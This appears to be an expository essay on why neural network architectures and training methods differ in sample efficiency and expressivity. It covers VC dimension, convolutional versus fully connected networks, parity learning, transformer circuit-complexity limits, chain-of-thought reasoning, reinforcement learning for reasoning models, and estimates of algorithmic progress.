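Real-valued weights make *H* infinite, so the formula does not apply directly to neural networks. The usual replacement for ln |*H*| is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the model type can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because a line can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen. For example, no line can produce the XOR labels on the corners of a square. The VC dimension is 20 for the parity functions of 20 bits, and 1,048,576 for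 all Boolean functions of 20 bits.

The number of examples needed to guarantee a low error on every possible task grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, and no number is enough if the VC dimension is infinite. The number of parameters is not a reliable substitute for the VC dimension. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) mentions the sine curves sin(α*x*), which have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension, because a wave with a high enough frequency can match any labels on any number of suitably placed points.

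The no-free-lunch theorem is the extreme case of this. Shalev-Shwartz's *Introduction to Machine Learning* states that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, for any learner and any number of training examples, there is a task on which the learner does essentially no better than guessing. Such a task can be constructed by arbitrarily labeling a set of inputs much larger than the training set, so that the training examples carry no information about the other labels. Every successful learner therefore depends on an inductive bias, an assumption that makes it favor some functions over others before it sees any data. Universal approximation doesn't provide one, and adding functions without adding a preference among them only increases the amount of data needed.

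### A provable gap between the two designs

Convolutional networks can represent fewer functions than fully connected ones, which puts an upper bound on the number of examples they need. This bound does not prove that fully connected networks need more, because gradient descent might steer them towards convolutional solutions anyway. Li and colleagues proved that on some tasks gradient descent does not steer them there.

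In the paper's main example, the inputs are *d* independent random numbers from a bell curve, and the label indicates whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A small convolutional network can apply one filter everywhere, square the results and pool each half into a single number. It has only a few weights to learn, so the number of examples it needs does not depend on *d*. A fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to *d*² just to get below some fixed error rate.

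The proof uses a symmetry of fully connected networks. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. Rotating that space scrambles the image by replacing each pixel with a mixture of all of them, so a photograph ends up looking like noise. The first layer of a fully connected network uses the inputs only through weighted sums, which don't change if the weights rotate along with the inputs. The random initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to these weights, so rotating the inputs rotates the steps too. A network trained and tested on scrambled images will therefore be just as accurate, on average, as one trained and tested on the originals.

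So a fully connected network that learns the original task must be equally able to learn every rotated version of it, and the examples must identify which version it is. Specifying a rotation in *d* dimensions takes *d*(*d* − 1)/2 numbers, while a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, so the number of examples needed grows as *d*². Convolutional networks lack this symmetry because scrambling the pixels destroys the patches they process.

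Li and colleagues also give a version with explicit constants. The network has to predict a weighted sum of its *d* squared inputs. The weights are unknown, but each training example includes the exact value of the sum. In the worst case, a fully connected network needs at least (1 − ε)*d*(*d* + 3)/2 − 1 examples to reduce its squared error to a fraction ε of the error from always predicting zero. For a convolutional network, *d* examples are enough. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with ε at 0.1 the fully connected network needs at least about 4.25 million examples, while 3,072 are enough for the convolutional network.

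These lower bounds hold for fully connected networks of any depth and width, so making the network larger does not help. A fully connected network can match a convolutional network only if it has more training examples, by a factor that grows with the size of the image.

The proof covers stochastic gradient descent from bell-curve initial weights, with or without momentum and a penalty on large weights. It does not cover Adam and AdaGrad, two popular methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight and so treat the pixel axes differently from other directions. Shuffling the pixels the same way in every image still makes no difference to a fully connected network trained with these methods, and for them Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap. The task is to tell whether two white pixels in a one-dimensional image are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. With 1,000 pixels,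 a fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to get the expected error down to a quarter, while nine are enough to give a convolutional network a 99% chance of making no errors.

All these tasks are designed in ways that suit convolutional networks, and none involves recognizing an object. Li and colleagues repeated the sum-of-squares comparison on real photographs, and the convolutional networks again did better, but the task was still artificial because it asked only which of two color channels was stronger overall.

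Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, separate the effects of the two assumptions by adding a locally connected network, which processes small patches of the input but has separate weights for each position. Another convolutional network generates the labels, so both assumptions are correct. If the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, weight sharing makes learning faster by a factor of exactly *P*, the number of positions. Because each training step uses a new example, weight sharing also reduces the number of examples needed by the same factor. Locality saves data too. With *D* features at each position, a convolutional network with the right filter size needs a number of examples proportional to *D*, while one with too large a filter needs about *D* log *D*.

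But neighboring parts of a photograph are strongly correlated, and Mori and Weber find that correlation can shrink the advantage of weight sharing. When they tuned the learning rate to the length of the run, the locally connected network had lower error than the convolutional network in short runs but higher error in long ones. The saving from a correct assumption therefore also varies. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still describes the theory of why convolutional networks beat fully connected ones as incomplete.

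### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard networks can memorize random labels. This ruled out the explanation suggested by classical theory, that all successful networks have a small effective range of functions. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. Standard networks still learned the labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings and only a modest increase in training time. Their accuracy on test images was about 10%, which is chance. On the much larger ImageNet set, a convolutional network memorized random labels from 1,000 classes for 95% of nearly 1.3 million images.

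A model type that can fit any labeling of the training set has a VC dimension so large that the classical bound puts no limit on its test error. Yet the same networks generalized well when trained in the same way on the true labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples with *d* inputs. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, and the networks they trained on those images had over a million.

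Their results also allow a comparison of the two designs at similar sizes. These figures are for training without any of the usual safeguards against memorization, such as penalties on large weights:

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (small Inception) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% |
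| Convolutional (small AlexNet) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% |

All four networks could fit both the true labels and random ones. Their test accuracies still differ by up to 35 percentage points, so the difference must come from which of the many fitting functions training found. The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Inception also uses batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, though its test accuracy was still 82% without it. A convolutional network also reuses each filter weight at many positions, so it uses more compute than a fully connected network with the same number of weights.

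More expressivity can even help. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described double descent, in which a model's test error first falls as the model grows, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again, sometimes below the earlier minimum. A large VC dimension is therefore a poor reason to expect failure on a particular task. The theorems still hold, because they concern guarantees for every possible task.

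The common explanation is that training prefers simple functions among those that fit. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a bound decades old already covers this case. For an error rate measured on *n* examples, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

where *P*(*h*) is a weight given to the function *h* before seeing the data. If every function in a finite set gets the same weight, ln(1/*P*(*h*)) is just ln |*H*| again. But the weights can instead favor functions with short descriptions, much as in Solomonoff induction, and then the penalty depends on the function that training found and not on how many others it might have found.

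Suppose a network trained on a million images in ten classes can be compressed to 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes). With δ at 0.01, its true error is at most 17 percentage points above its training error, however many weights it had before compression. A network that has memorized a million random labels can't be compressed below about 3.3 million bits, because the labels take that much space. The bound on its error then exceeds 100% and is uninformative, so this bound distinguishes the two cases, which VC dimension could not do.

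Wilson concludes that hard restrictions like those in a convolutional network are unnecessary, and that a flexible model with a mild preference for the same structure can do as well. The best evidence for this is that vision transformers, which do not have the convolutional restrictions, can respond more consistently to shifted images after training than convolutional networks do. (Real convolutional networks respond a little unevenly because of the way they shrink images between layers.)

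Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling the preferred functions "simple" does not explain why they predict well. The length of a description depends on the language used to write it, and the compression bound is tight only if functions that fit real data compress well, which is an assumption about the data. Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar problem. In linear models, gradient descent picks the fitting solution with the smallest weights, but when they preprocessed a set of handwritten digits, the size of those weights rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved. The objection seems right, and the explanation is unfinished. But both sides look for it in the match between a learner's preferences and the data, not in the range of functions a network can represent.

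### The 1989 digit recognizer, retrained in 2022

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. Backpropagation set all its weights, whereas researchers had tuned some weights in earlier networks by hand, according to Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of teaching notebooks. The notebooks are based on a rerun of the experiment that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2022. He wanted to find out how much 33 years of research could improve the result without enlarging the network.

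Karpathy kept the four layers, the 9,760 weights and the training set of 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original images seem to be lost, so shrunken digits from MNIST, a later standard collection, took their place, and Karpathy had to guess some details of the initial weights and connections. The 1989 paper reported a test error of 5.0%, and the rerun got 4.09%. Training had taken three days on a workstation, and now took about 90 seconds on a laptop. Karpathy then updated the training methods one at a time, keeping each change:

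| Training method | Passes over the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1989, approximately | 23 | 4.09% |
| Log-probability loss instead of squared error | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the weight updates | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training), with ReLUs | 80 | 1.59% |

Mistakes on the 2,007 test digits fell from 82 to 32. With so few mistakes, the smaller differences in the table could be chance. Karpathy also appears to have chosen the changes while checking his results on the same test digits, which would make the final count slightly too low. But neither chance nor this selection could account for the overall drop.

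Almost none of the improvement came from new representable functions. Switching to ReLUs changes what the network can compute, but Karpathy found that this switch alone brought no substantial gain. The largest improvement came with the shifted images, which add no new information about handwriting. They train the network to recognize a digit as the same when it moves by a pixel, much as convolutional filters build in the assumption that an edge is the same feature wherever it appears. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect on ImageNet, where altering the training images in ways that leave the label unchanged raised test accuracy from 60% to 73%. Karpathy also tried a tiny transformer with about the same number of weights and operations, but it could not match the convolutional network on so little data.

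More data helped too. Training on 50,000 images gave an error of 2.74% with the 1989 methods and 1.25% with the modern ones. So the modern methods did better on the original images (1.59%) than the 1989 methods did on nearly seven times as many.

Running the 1989 methods for more passes over the original images made little difference, so for this network and data set, longer training alone does not appear to be enough to match the modern methods. The modern methods took almost four times as much training, which in 1989 would have meant nearly twelve days instead of three. A forecaster who tracked only the compute used to train this network would have seen it rise, but missed that the same 9,760 weights and 7,291 images could give 60% fewer mistakes.

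## Parity and step-by-step reasoning: where expressivity did change

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. The string 10110101 has five ones, so its parity is 1. On two bits, parity is XOR, which Rosenblatt's perceptron could not compute. The earlier 20-bit example used hidden parity, a harder version in which the learner has to work out which positions count.

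Networks can represent hidden parity, but gradient descent fails to find it. Some problems closely related to ordinary parity are difficult for a different reason, because a transformer seems unable to represent solutions to them for long inputs unless it writes down intermediate results.

### A function that gradient descent fails to find

A network with one hidden layer can compute any hidden parity. Each hidden unit adds up the bits that count, and the units' combined output is a zigzag that is high when the total is odd and low when it is even. For *d* bits, 3*d*/2 ReLUs are enough. The task also needs little data, usually a few dozen random examples for 20 bits.

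In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with 10*d* ReLUs on randomly chosen hidden parities of *d*-bit inputs. Learning became harder as *d* grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after any reasonable amount of training.

The networks fail because the gradient hardly depends on which parity is the right one. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the loss is the squared error. For each weight, the only part of the gradient that depends on the target is an average over all inputs of the label times the output's sensitivity to that weight. This average measures how well the labels line up with a pattern that the network has already fixed. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their patterns of +1 and −1 are at right angles, like the axes of a space with 2ᵈ dimensions. By Pythagoras'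 theorem, the squared correlations of one fixed pattern with all these axes add up to the pattern's own mean square, *G*². Averaged over the possible targets, this gives

average squared signal = *G*²/2ᵈ

With 30 bits, the typical signal is about *G*/33,000. An average over *m* random examples has noise of about *G*/√*m*, so the signal stands out only once *m* reaches about 2³⁰, or a billion. Each additional bit doubles the number of examples needed.

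The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network would not help. But *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the bound does not prove that stochastic gradient descent can't learn parity, because the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples. Other kinds of methods can learn parity quickly. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, mention Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, which needs a number of examples proportional to *d* and about *d*³ steps, or roughly 27,000 steps for 30 bits. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, nearly all of the network's error is optimization error.

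### What a transformer can compute before it writes anything

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result. If the model's first output token has to be the answer, the whole calculation must fit into one pass through the layers.

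Computer scientists describe such calculations with circuits of simple gates, each of which outputs 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth is the time a perfectly parallel computer would need. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates can have any number of inputs, and they include threshold gates, which test whether at least (or at most) *k* of their inputs are 1.

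Parity is in TC⁰. For eight bits, the first level has eight gates, which test whether the number of ones is at least 1, at most 1, at least 3, at most 3, and so on up to 7. If the number is even, exactly four tests succeed. If it is odd, it equals one of the thresholds, and both tests for that threshold succeed, so the total is five. For 10110101, which has five ones, the successful tests are "at least 1", "at least 3", "at least 5", "at most 5" and "at most 7". A final gate checks whether at least five tests succeeded. A string of a million bits would need about a million gates but only two levels.

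A transformer can do much the same in one pass. Attention averages the eight bits to get 0.625, or five eighths, and the small network after it maps each possible multiple of one eighth to odd or even. On longer strings the possible averages move closer together, so the model needs more precise numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, note that a common 16-bit format has no way to represent 257, so a model that uses it cannot take an exact even average over 257 tokens. They prove that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed precision can't compute parity on arbitrarily long strings. In practice one layer was enough to learn parity at the lengths they tried. (This does not contradict the failures above, because here every bit counts and there is no hidden subset to find.)

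In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal let a transformer's numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the input's length, to about 20 bits for a million tokens. They prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can then solve only problems in TC⁰. Roughly, this is because each layer consists of sums, multiplications and divisions, which threshold circuits can compute at constant depth, so a fixed number of layers also needs only constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the same limit holds at precision far higher than is practical.

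The simplest problem that this may exclude is working out where five cups in a row end up after a list of instructions for rearranging them. Anyone can solve it by following the instructions one at a time, since there are only 120 possible arrangements to keep track of. But the order of the instructions matters, so counting does not help as it does with parity. A more complicated circuit of constant depth can solve the problem for four cups. For five cups, David Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

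Nobody has proved that NC¹ contains anything outside TC⁰, though most complexity theorists believe it does. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August 2026 overview, still describes the classes beyond TC⁰ as "believed" to be more powerful. Merrill and Sabharwal have to assume that TC⁰ differs from the much larger class NP even to show that transformers can't decide every case of satisfiability, one of the best-known hard problems in computer science.

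Their limit also concerns inputs of unlimited length. A circuit can combine neighboring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 instructions. If each round took two or three layers, a transformer with 30 layers could in principle handle such a list in one pass. So the answer to the matching question is yes for any given length, but no for all lengths at once if the conjecture holds, because any fixed number of layers eventually becomes too few.

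### How written steps lift the limit

A language model normally produces one token at a time and reads each token back before it produces the next. A chain of thought uses this loop for calculation, because the model writes intermediate text before it answers. For parity, each step can combine the previous result with one new bit:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
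| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last entry is the answer. Each step is an XOR of two bits, so the model no longer needs an accurate average over the whole string. The same method works for the cups if the model writes the current arrangement after each instruction. The model feeds each token it writes back into its first layer, so eight steps through a 30-layer model can amount to 240 layers of serial calculation.

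Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a gap of this kind for two school math tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations, both modulo a prime number to avoid fractions. If NC¹ differs from TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can directly answer problems of every length, even if its width grows polynomially with the length. But a transformer of constant size, with four or five layers, can write out a correct step-by-step solution to problems of any length.

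How much the steps add depends on how many there are. Most of the following table comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), and the last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

| Steps written for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most slightly more (problems that need memory proportional to log *n*) |
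| Proportional to *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed memory can compute in one reading, including the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Very short chains hardly help because a parallel circuit could check every possible chain at once and keep the consistent one. If each step writes one bit, ten steps allow only 1,024 different chains, but 1,000 steps allow far too many to check this way. Li, Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can imitate any circuit of *T* gates in *T* steps by writing the value of one gate per step. They suggest that this explains an earlier finding that models did no better when they wrote a row of dots in place of their reasoning than when they answered directly, since dots don't carry intermediate results forward.

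The constructions behind the table make some technical assumptions, for instance that attention either ignores a token or weights it equally with others, and they prove only that suitable weights exist. But experiments with small transformers agree with them fairly well. Feng and colleagues trained models on a million examples of each of four tasks, the two above plus two standard programming exercises. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even with five layers, while three-layer models that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect. For sets of five equations, the written solution was about 500 tokens long.

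This comparison leaves open whether the steps helped by allowing more calculation or by providing more information during training. Li, Liu and colleagues separated the two on the five-cup problem. They trained one group of models only on the final answers. A second group also had to predict every intermediate arrangement, but could not use these predictions as input. A third group wrote out the arrangements and used them as input. The second group received the same extra information in training as the third, and each model trained on up to 64 million fresh examples. Only the third group solved the task well. Without written steps, accuracy stayed near 20% in most cases, the same as guessing one of five cups.

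I think this is the clearest case so far of a gain that didn't come from efficiency alone. At these depths, more data and better labels did not make up for the missing serial steps, and the theory explains why.

### Written steps also make learning easier

Written steps also make hidden parity easier to learn. Kim and Suzuki split the problem into a tree of two-bit parities. If the answer depends on 32 of 64 bits, the model computes the parity of each of 16 pairs, then pairs up the results and repeats until one value is left, for 31 parities in all. They prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient step if training supplies the correct intermediate values.

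The signal is strong because each part of the task is small. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 positions out of 64, but only 2,016 ways to choose a pair of input bits. If the bits and their parity are written as +1 or −1, multiplying the two correct bits by their parity gives +1 on every example. For a wrong pair, the products are a random mixture of +1 and −1 that mostly cancels out.

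In the experiment, with 100,000 examples, a model trained only on final answers got stuck almost immediately at the loss it would get by always predicting zero. This model also ran 31 rounds of calculation, so it had enough serial steps and lacked only the training signal. A model that trained on the intermediate parities but had to build on its own early mistakes also failed. The model that received the correct earlier values at each step solved the problem, as did one with a filter that held back later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

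Extra labels did not help with the five cups without extra calculation, and the reverse was true for hidden parity. Written steps provide both, so success with chain of thought does not by itself show which one was missing.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) extends this to predictors barely more complex than perceptrons. Two perceptrons in a row can compute XOR if the first writes down its result for the second to use. The first outputs *a* = 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 2, and the second outputs 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*a* ≥ 1. In the same way, a chain of *T* linear predictions can imitate any circuit of *T* threshold gates, and so any efficient computer program. Each prediction is easy to learn on its own because the training text contains its correct answer.

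But somebody has to supply that text. Malach therefore treats the number of intermediate tokens as a separate resource, alongside examples and computing time, and shows that these resources trade off against each other. If each step combines *k* bits instead of two, a parity on *n* bits takes about *n*/*k* steps, but the time to learn each step by gradient methods grows exponentially with *k*.

As a practical test, he trained a small network without attention on fully worked multiplications of four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. This comparison favors the small network because it had trained only on this task. A transformer with 7 billion parameters that had trained on worked arithmetic also scored 96.9%, so the worked steps seem to have mattered more here than the network's design.

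Written steps can also reduce the number of examples needed for learning. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that applies the same unknown rule *T* times and gives the last token as its answer. If the examples show only answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to *T*, so in the worst case a chain of 1,000 steps takes about 1,000 times as many examples as a single step. If the examples also show the steps, the number grows at most with the logarithm of *T*. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) improves this to a bound that does not depend on *T*. It also shows that when learning from answers alone, almost any rate can occur, from no growth to growth proportional to *T*.

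Because the rule is the same at every step, a learner has to find one rule instead of *T*, much as a convolutional network learns one filter for the whole image. Showing the learner the steps is not guaranteed to reduce the number of examples it needs. If the set of possible rules is finite, as with parities or with any network that stores its weights at fixed precision, Joshi and colleagues give a bound on that number that depends only on the size of the set, even when the learner sees only answers. Showing the steps more reliably saves computing time. Finding a rule that fits the examples is then feasible whenever it is feasible for a single step, whereas from answers alone it may not be.

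### Reasoning models and what reinforcement learning adds

Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of thought before they answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts many problems, an automatic checker marks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. These reasoning models can do far more serial calculation on a hard question than their layers alone allow. This is one reason models such as GPT-4o and o3 can have similar prediction loss but very different capability.

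The theory implies, roughly, that accuracy should rise with the length of the reasoning until the chain is long enough for the method in use, and then level off. Parity on eight bits takes eight steps by the method above, so a ninth adds nothing. A longer chain also has more steps where a mistake can occur. So there is no reason to expect each extra thousand tokens to help equally, or to help at all on questions that a model can already answer in one pass.

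Reinforcement learning does not change what the architecture can represent, since the network has the same layers before and after. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches new abilities or only brings out existing ones. Some recent evidence supports the second view. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. Fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's response could bring its performance close to that of its trained counterpart. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the word "Alright" is such a cue for Qwen3. Two tokens contain almost no information about how to solve a problem, so the base model must already have had much of the ability.

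*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school math problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning but right afterward. The original model got 24% right on a single try, but solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers. But when training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which the study counts as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

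Other papers argue that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and takes them as direct evidence of this. The features suggest that training built something, but they don't rule out that the base model could have solved the same problems with enough attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the model better at small sub-tasks it can already solve, until it can string them together.

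A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 80% of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer. The base model then succeeds about once in 87 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model succeeds about two times in three. Someone who samples the base model a few hundred times will conclude that the ability was there all along. But with 200 steps, the base model would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ attempts, and the trained model about 57. The improvement in each step is the same, but no realistic amount of sampling could replace the training for the 200-step solution.

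Sampling a base model many times raises the matching question again, with attempts as the resource, though someone also has to recognize the correct attempt. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a review from February 2026, reaches the compatible view that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may enable new behavior near the limit of what it can do.

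### Loops and padding instead of words

A transformer can also do serial calculation without writing out text. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, which adds depth without adding parameters. A padded transformer receives extra blank tokens after the input, which let it do more computation in parallel. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) defines both designs precisely, and *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that the two together can do more than either alone.

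A problem can take fewer loops than written steps, because a written step adds only one token while a loop updates every position at once. The five-cup problem with 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 written steps by the obvious method, but only about ten loops if each loop combines neighboring pairs. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that loops can do everything the same number of deterministic written steps can do, and more when that number is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

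Most successes with looped designs so far are on narrow tasks, though *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) reports that these designs have begun to scale to general language modeling. Developers can't write out the correct internal states of a loop for a model to copy in training, as they can with reasoning steps in text. They have to find other training signals, such as matching the internal states of a model that does write its steps.

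### The objection from recurrent networks

A skeptic could reply that an older design, the recurrent network, was already able to represent everything that a transformer with a chain of thought can. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each token to the next. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, which means that a suitable network of fixed size can run any computer program.

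But their proof needs numbers of unlimited precision, because the network keeps its memory in the digits of a few numbers. To store a bit *b*, it can replace a number *x* with *x*/4 + (2*b* + 1)/4. Starting from 0 and storing 1, 0 and 1 gives 0.75, then 0.4375, then 0.859375. The last bit stored was a 1 exactly when the number is at least one half, and reversing the formula recovers the earlier number. Each stored bit uses two binary digits, so a 16-bit number can hold at most eight bits, and a memory of a million bits would take a number with two million binary digits. The proofs about chain of thought avoid this by keeping the memory in the text, and Merrill and Sabharwal's proof needs precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's total length.

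At ordinary precision, a recurrent network has a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is. For example, a state of a thousand 16-bit numbers holds 16,000 bits. Parity needs only one bit and the five cups need seven, so a tiny recurrent network can represent both at any input length without writing out intermediate steps.

The skeptic is right about these two problems. Transformers lack an ability that older networks had, and writing out intermediate steps restores it. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limitation comes from the parallel processing that makes transformers efficient to train at large scale, and that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

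The objection fails for tasks that require more memory as the input grows. Feng and colleagues proved that a recurrent network of constant size can't solve their arithmetic and equation tasks even if it generates the same steps as a transformer. A transformer of constant size can solve them because it can access its entire input and all its earlier output. Enlarging the recurrent network by any finite amount still leaves some inputs too long for it, so by the matching question this is a gap in expressivity.

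Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem, like the universal approximation theorem, gives no method for finding the right weights. This omission matters for hidden parity, because the result of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about uninformative gradients also applies to recurrent networks. But Wies and colleagues proved that a simple type of recurrent network learns hidden parities efficiently when its training includes the intermediate parities, so the old design was adequate in that case once it had worked solutions to learn from.

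## How fast the compute needed for a fixed performance has fallen

Forecasters often want to combine all such improvements into a single number, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given performance falls each year. Researchers usually call this "algorithmic progress", but nearly all the estimates also include gains from better training data, so "software progress" is more accurate.

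Researchers measure how fast the required compute has fallen using two methods. They can fix a level of performance and, for each date, look for the model that reached it with the least compute. Or they can fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date, and use it to calculate the reduction in compute.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the first method on image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Their own copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. For each later network, they found how many passes over the training images it took to reach that accuracy, then multiplied that by the number of images and the operations per image to get the training compute.

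| Network | Total saving | Saving from fewer passes | Saving in compute per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

AlexNet trained for 90 passes over the training data, and EfficientNet-b0 matched its performance after 4, about 22 times fewer. Each pass also took half as much compute, so EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute in total. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute per pass as AlexNet, but it needed so few passes that its total was still lower.

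Hernandez and Brown estimate that the compute needed halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient. The rate was nearly the same for a higher target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50. Machine translation improved much faster. In 2017, a transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute.

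The figure of 44 is uncertain because it depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Many of the later networks reached the target on the 31st pass, just after the usual schedule cuts the size of the training steps tenfold. A smoother schedule often raised the measured saving by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

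In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used the second method on image recognition. They found that better methods halved the compute needed about every 9 months, which is a 2.5-fold reduction each year. They estimated that better methods accounted for somewhere between 25% and 70% of the total improvement.

### Fitting an equation

The first method needs several models close to the same level of performance. An equation can use models of any quality, because it also estimates how much extra compute is worth. Take three invented models, where C is a successor to B from the same developer:

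| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 10²² | 50 |
| B | 2024 | 10²⁴ | 70 |
| C | 2025 | 10²⁴ | 75 |

Between A and B, a hundred times the compute adds 20 points, so ten times the compute adds 10. C beats B by 5 points with the same compute. That is half the gain from a tenfold increase, so one year of new methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by √10, or about 3.2. This factor is estimated from the gap between A and B because no two of the models have the same score.

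Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by the loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection. Their equation extends one that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022 for transformers:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α) × e^(−*at*) + (*B*/*D*^β) × e^(−*bt*)

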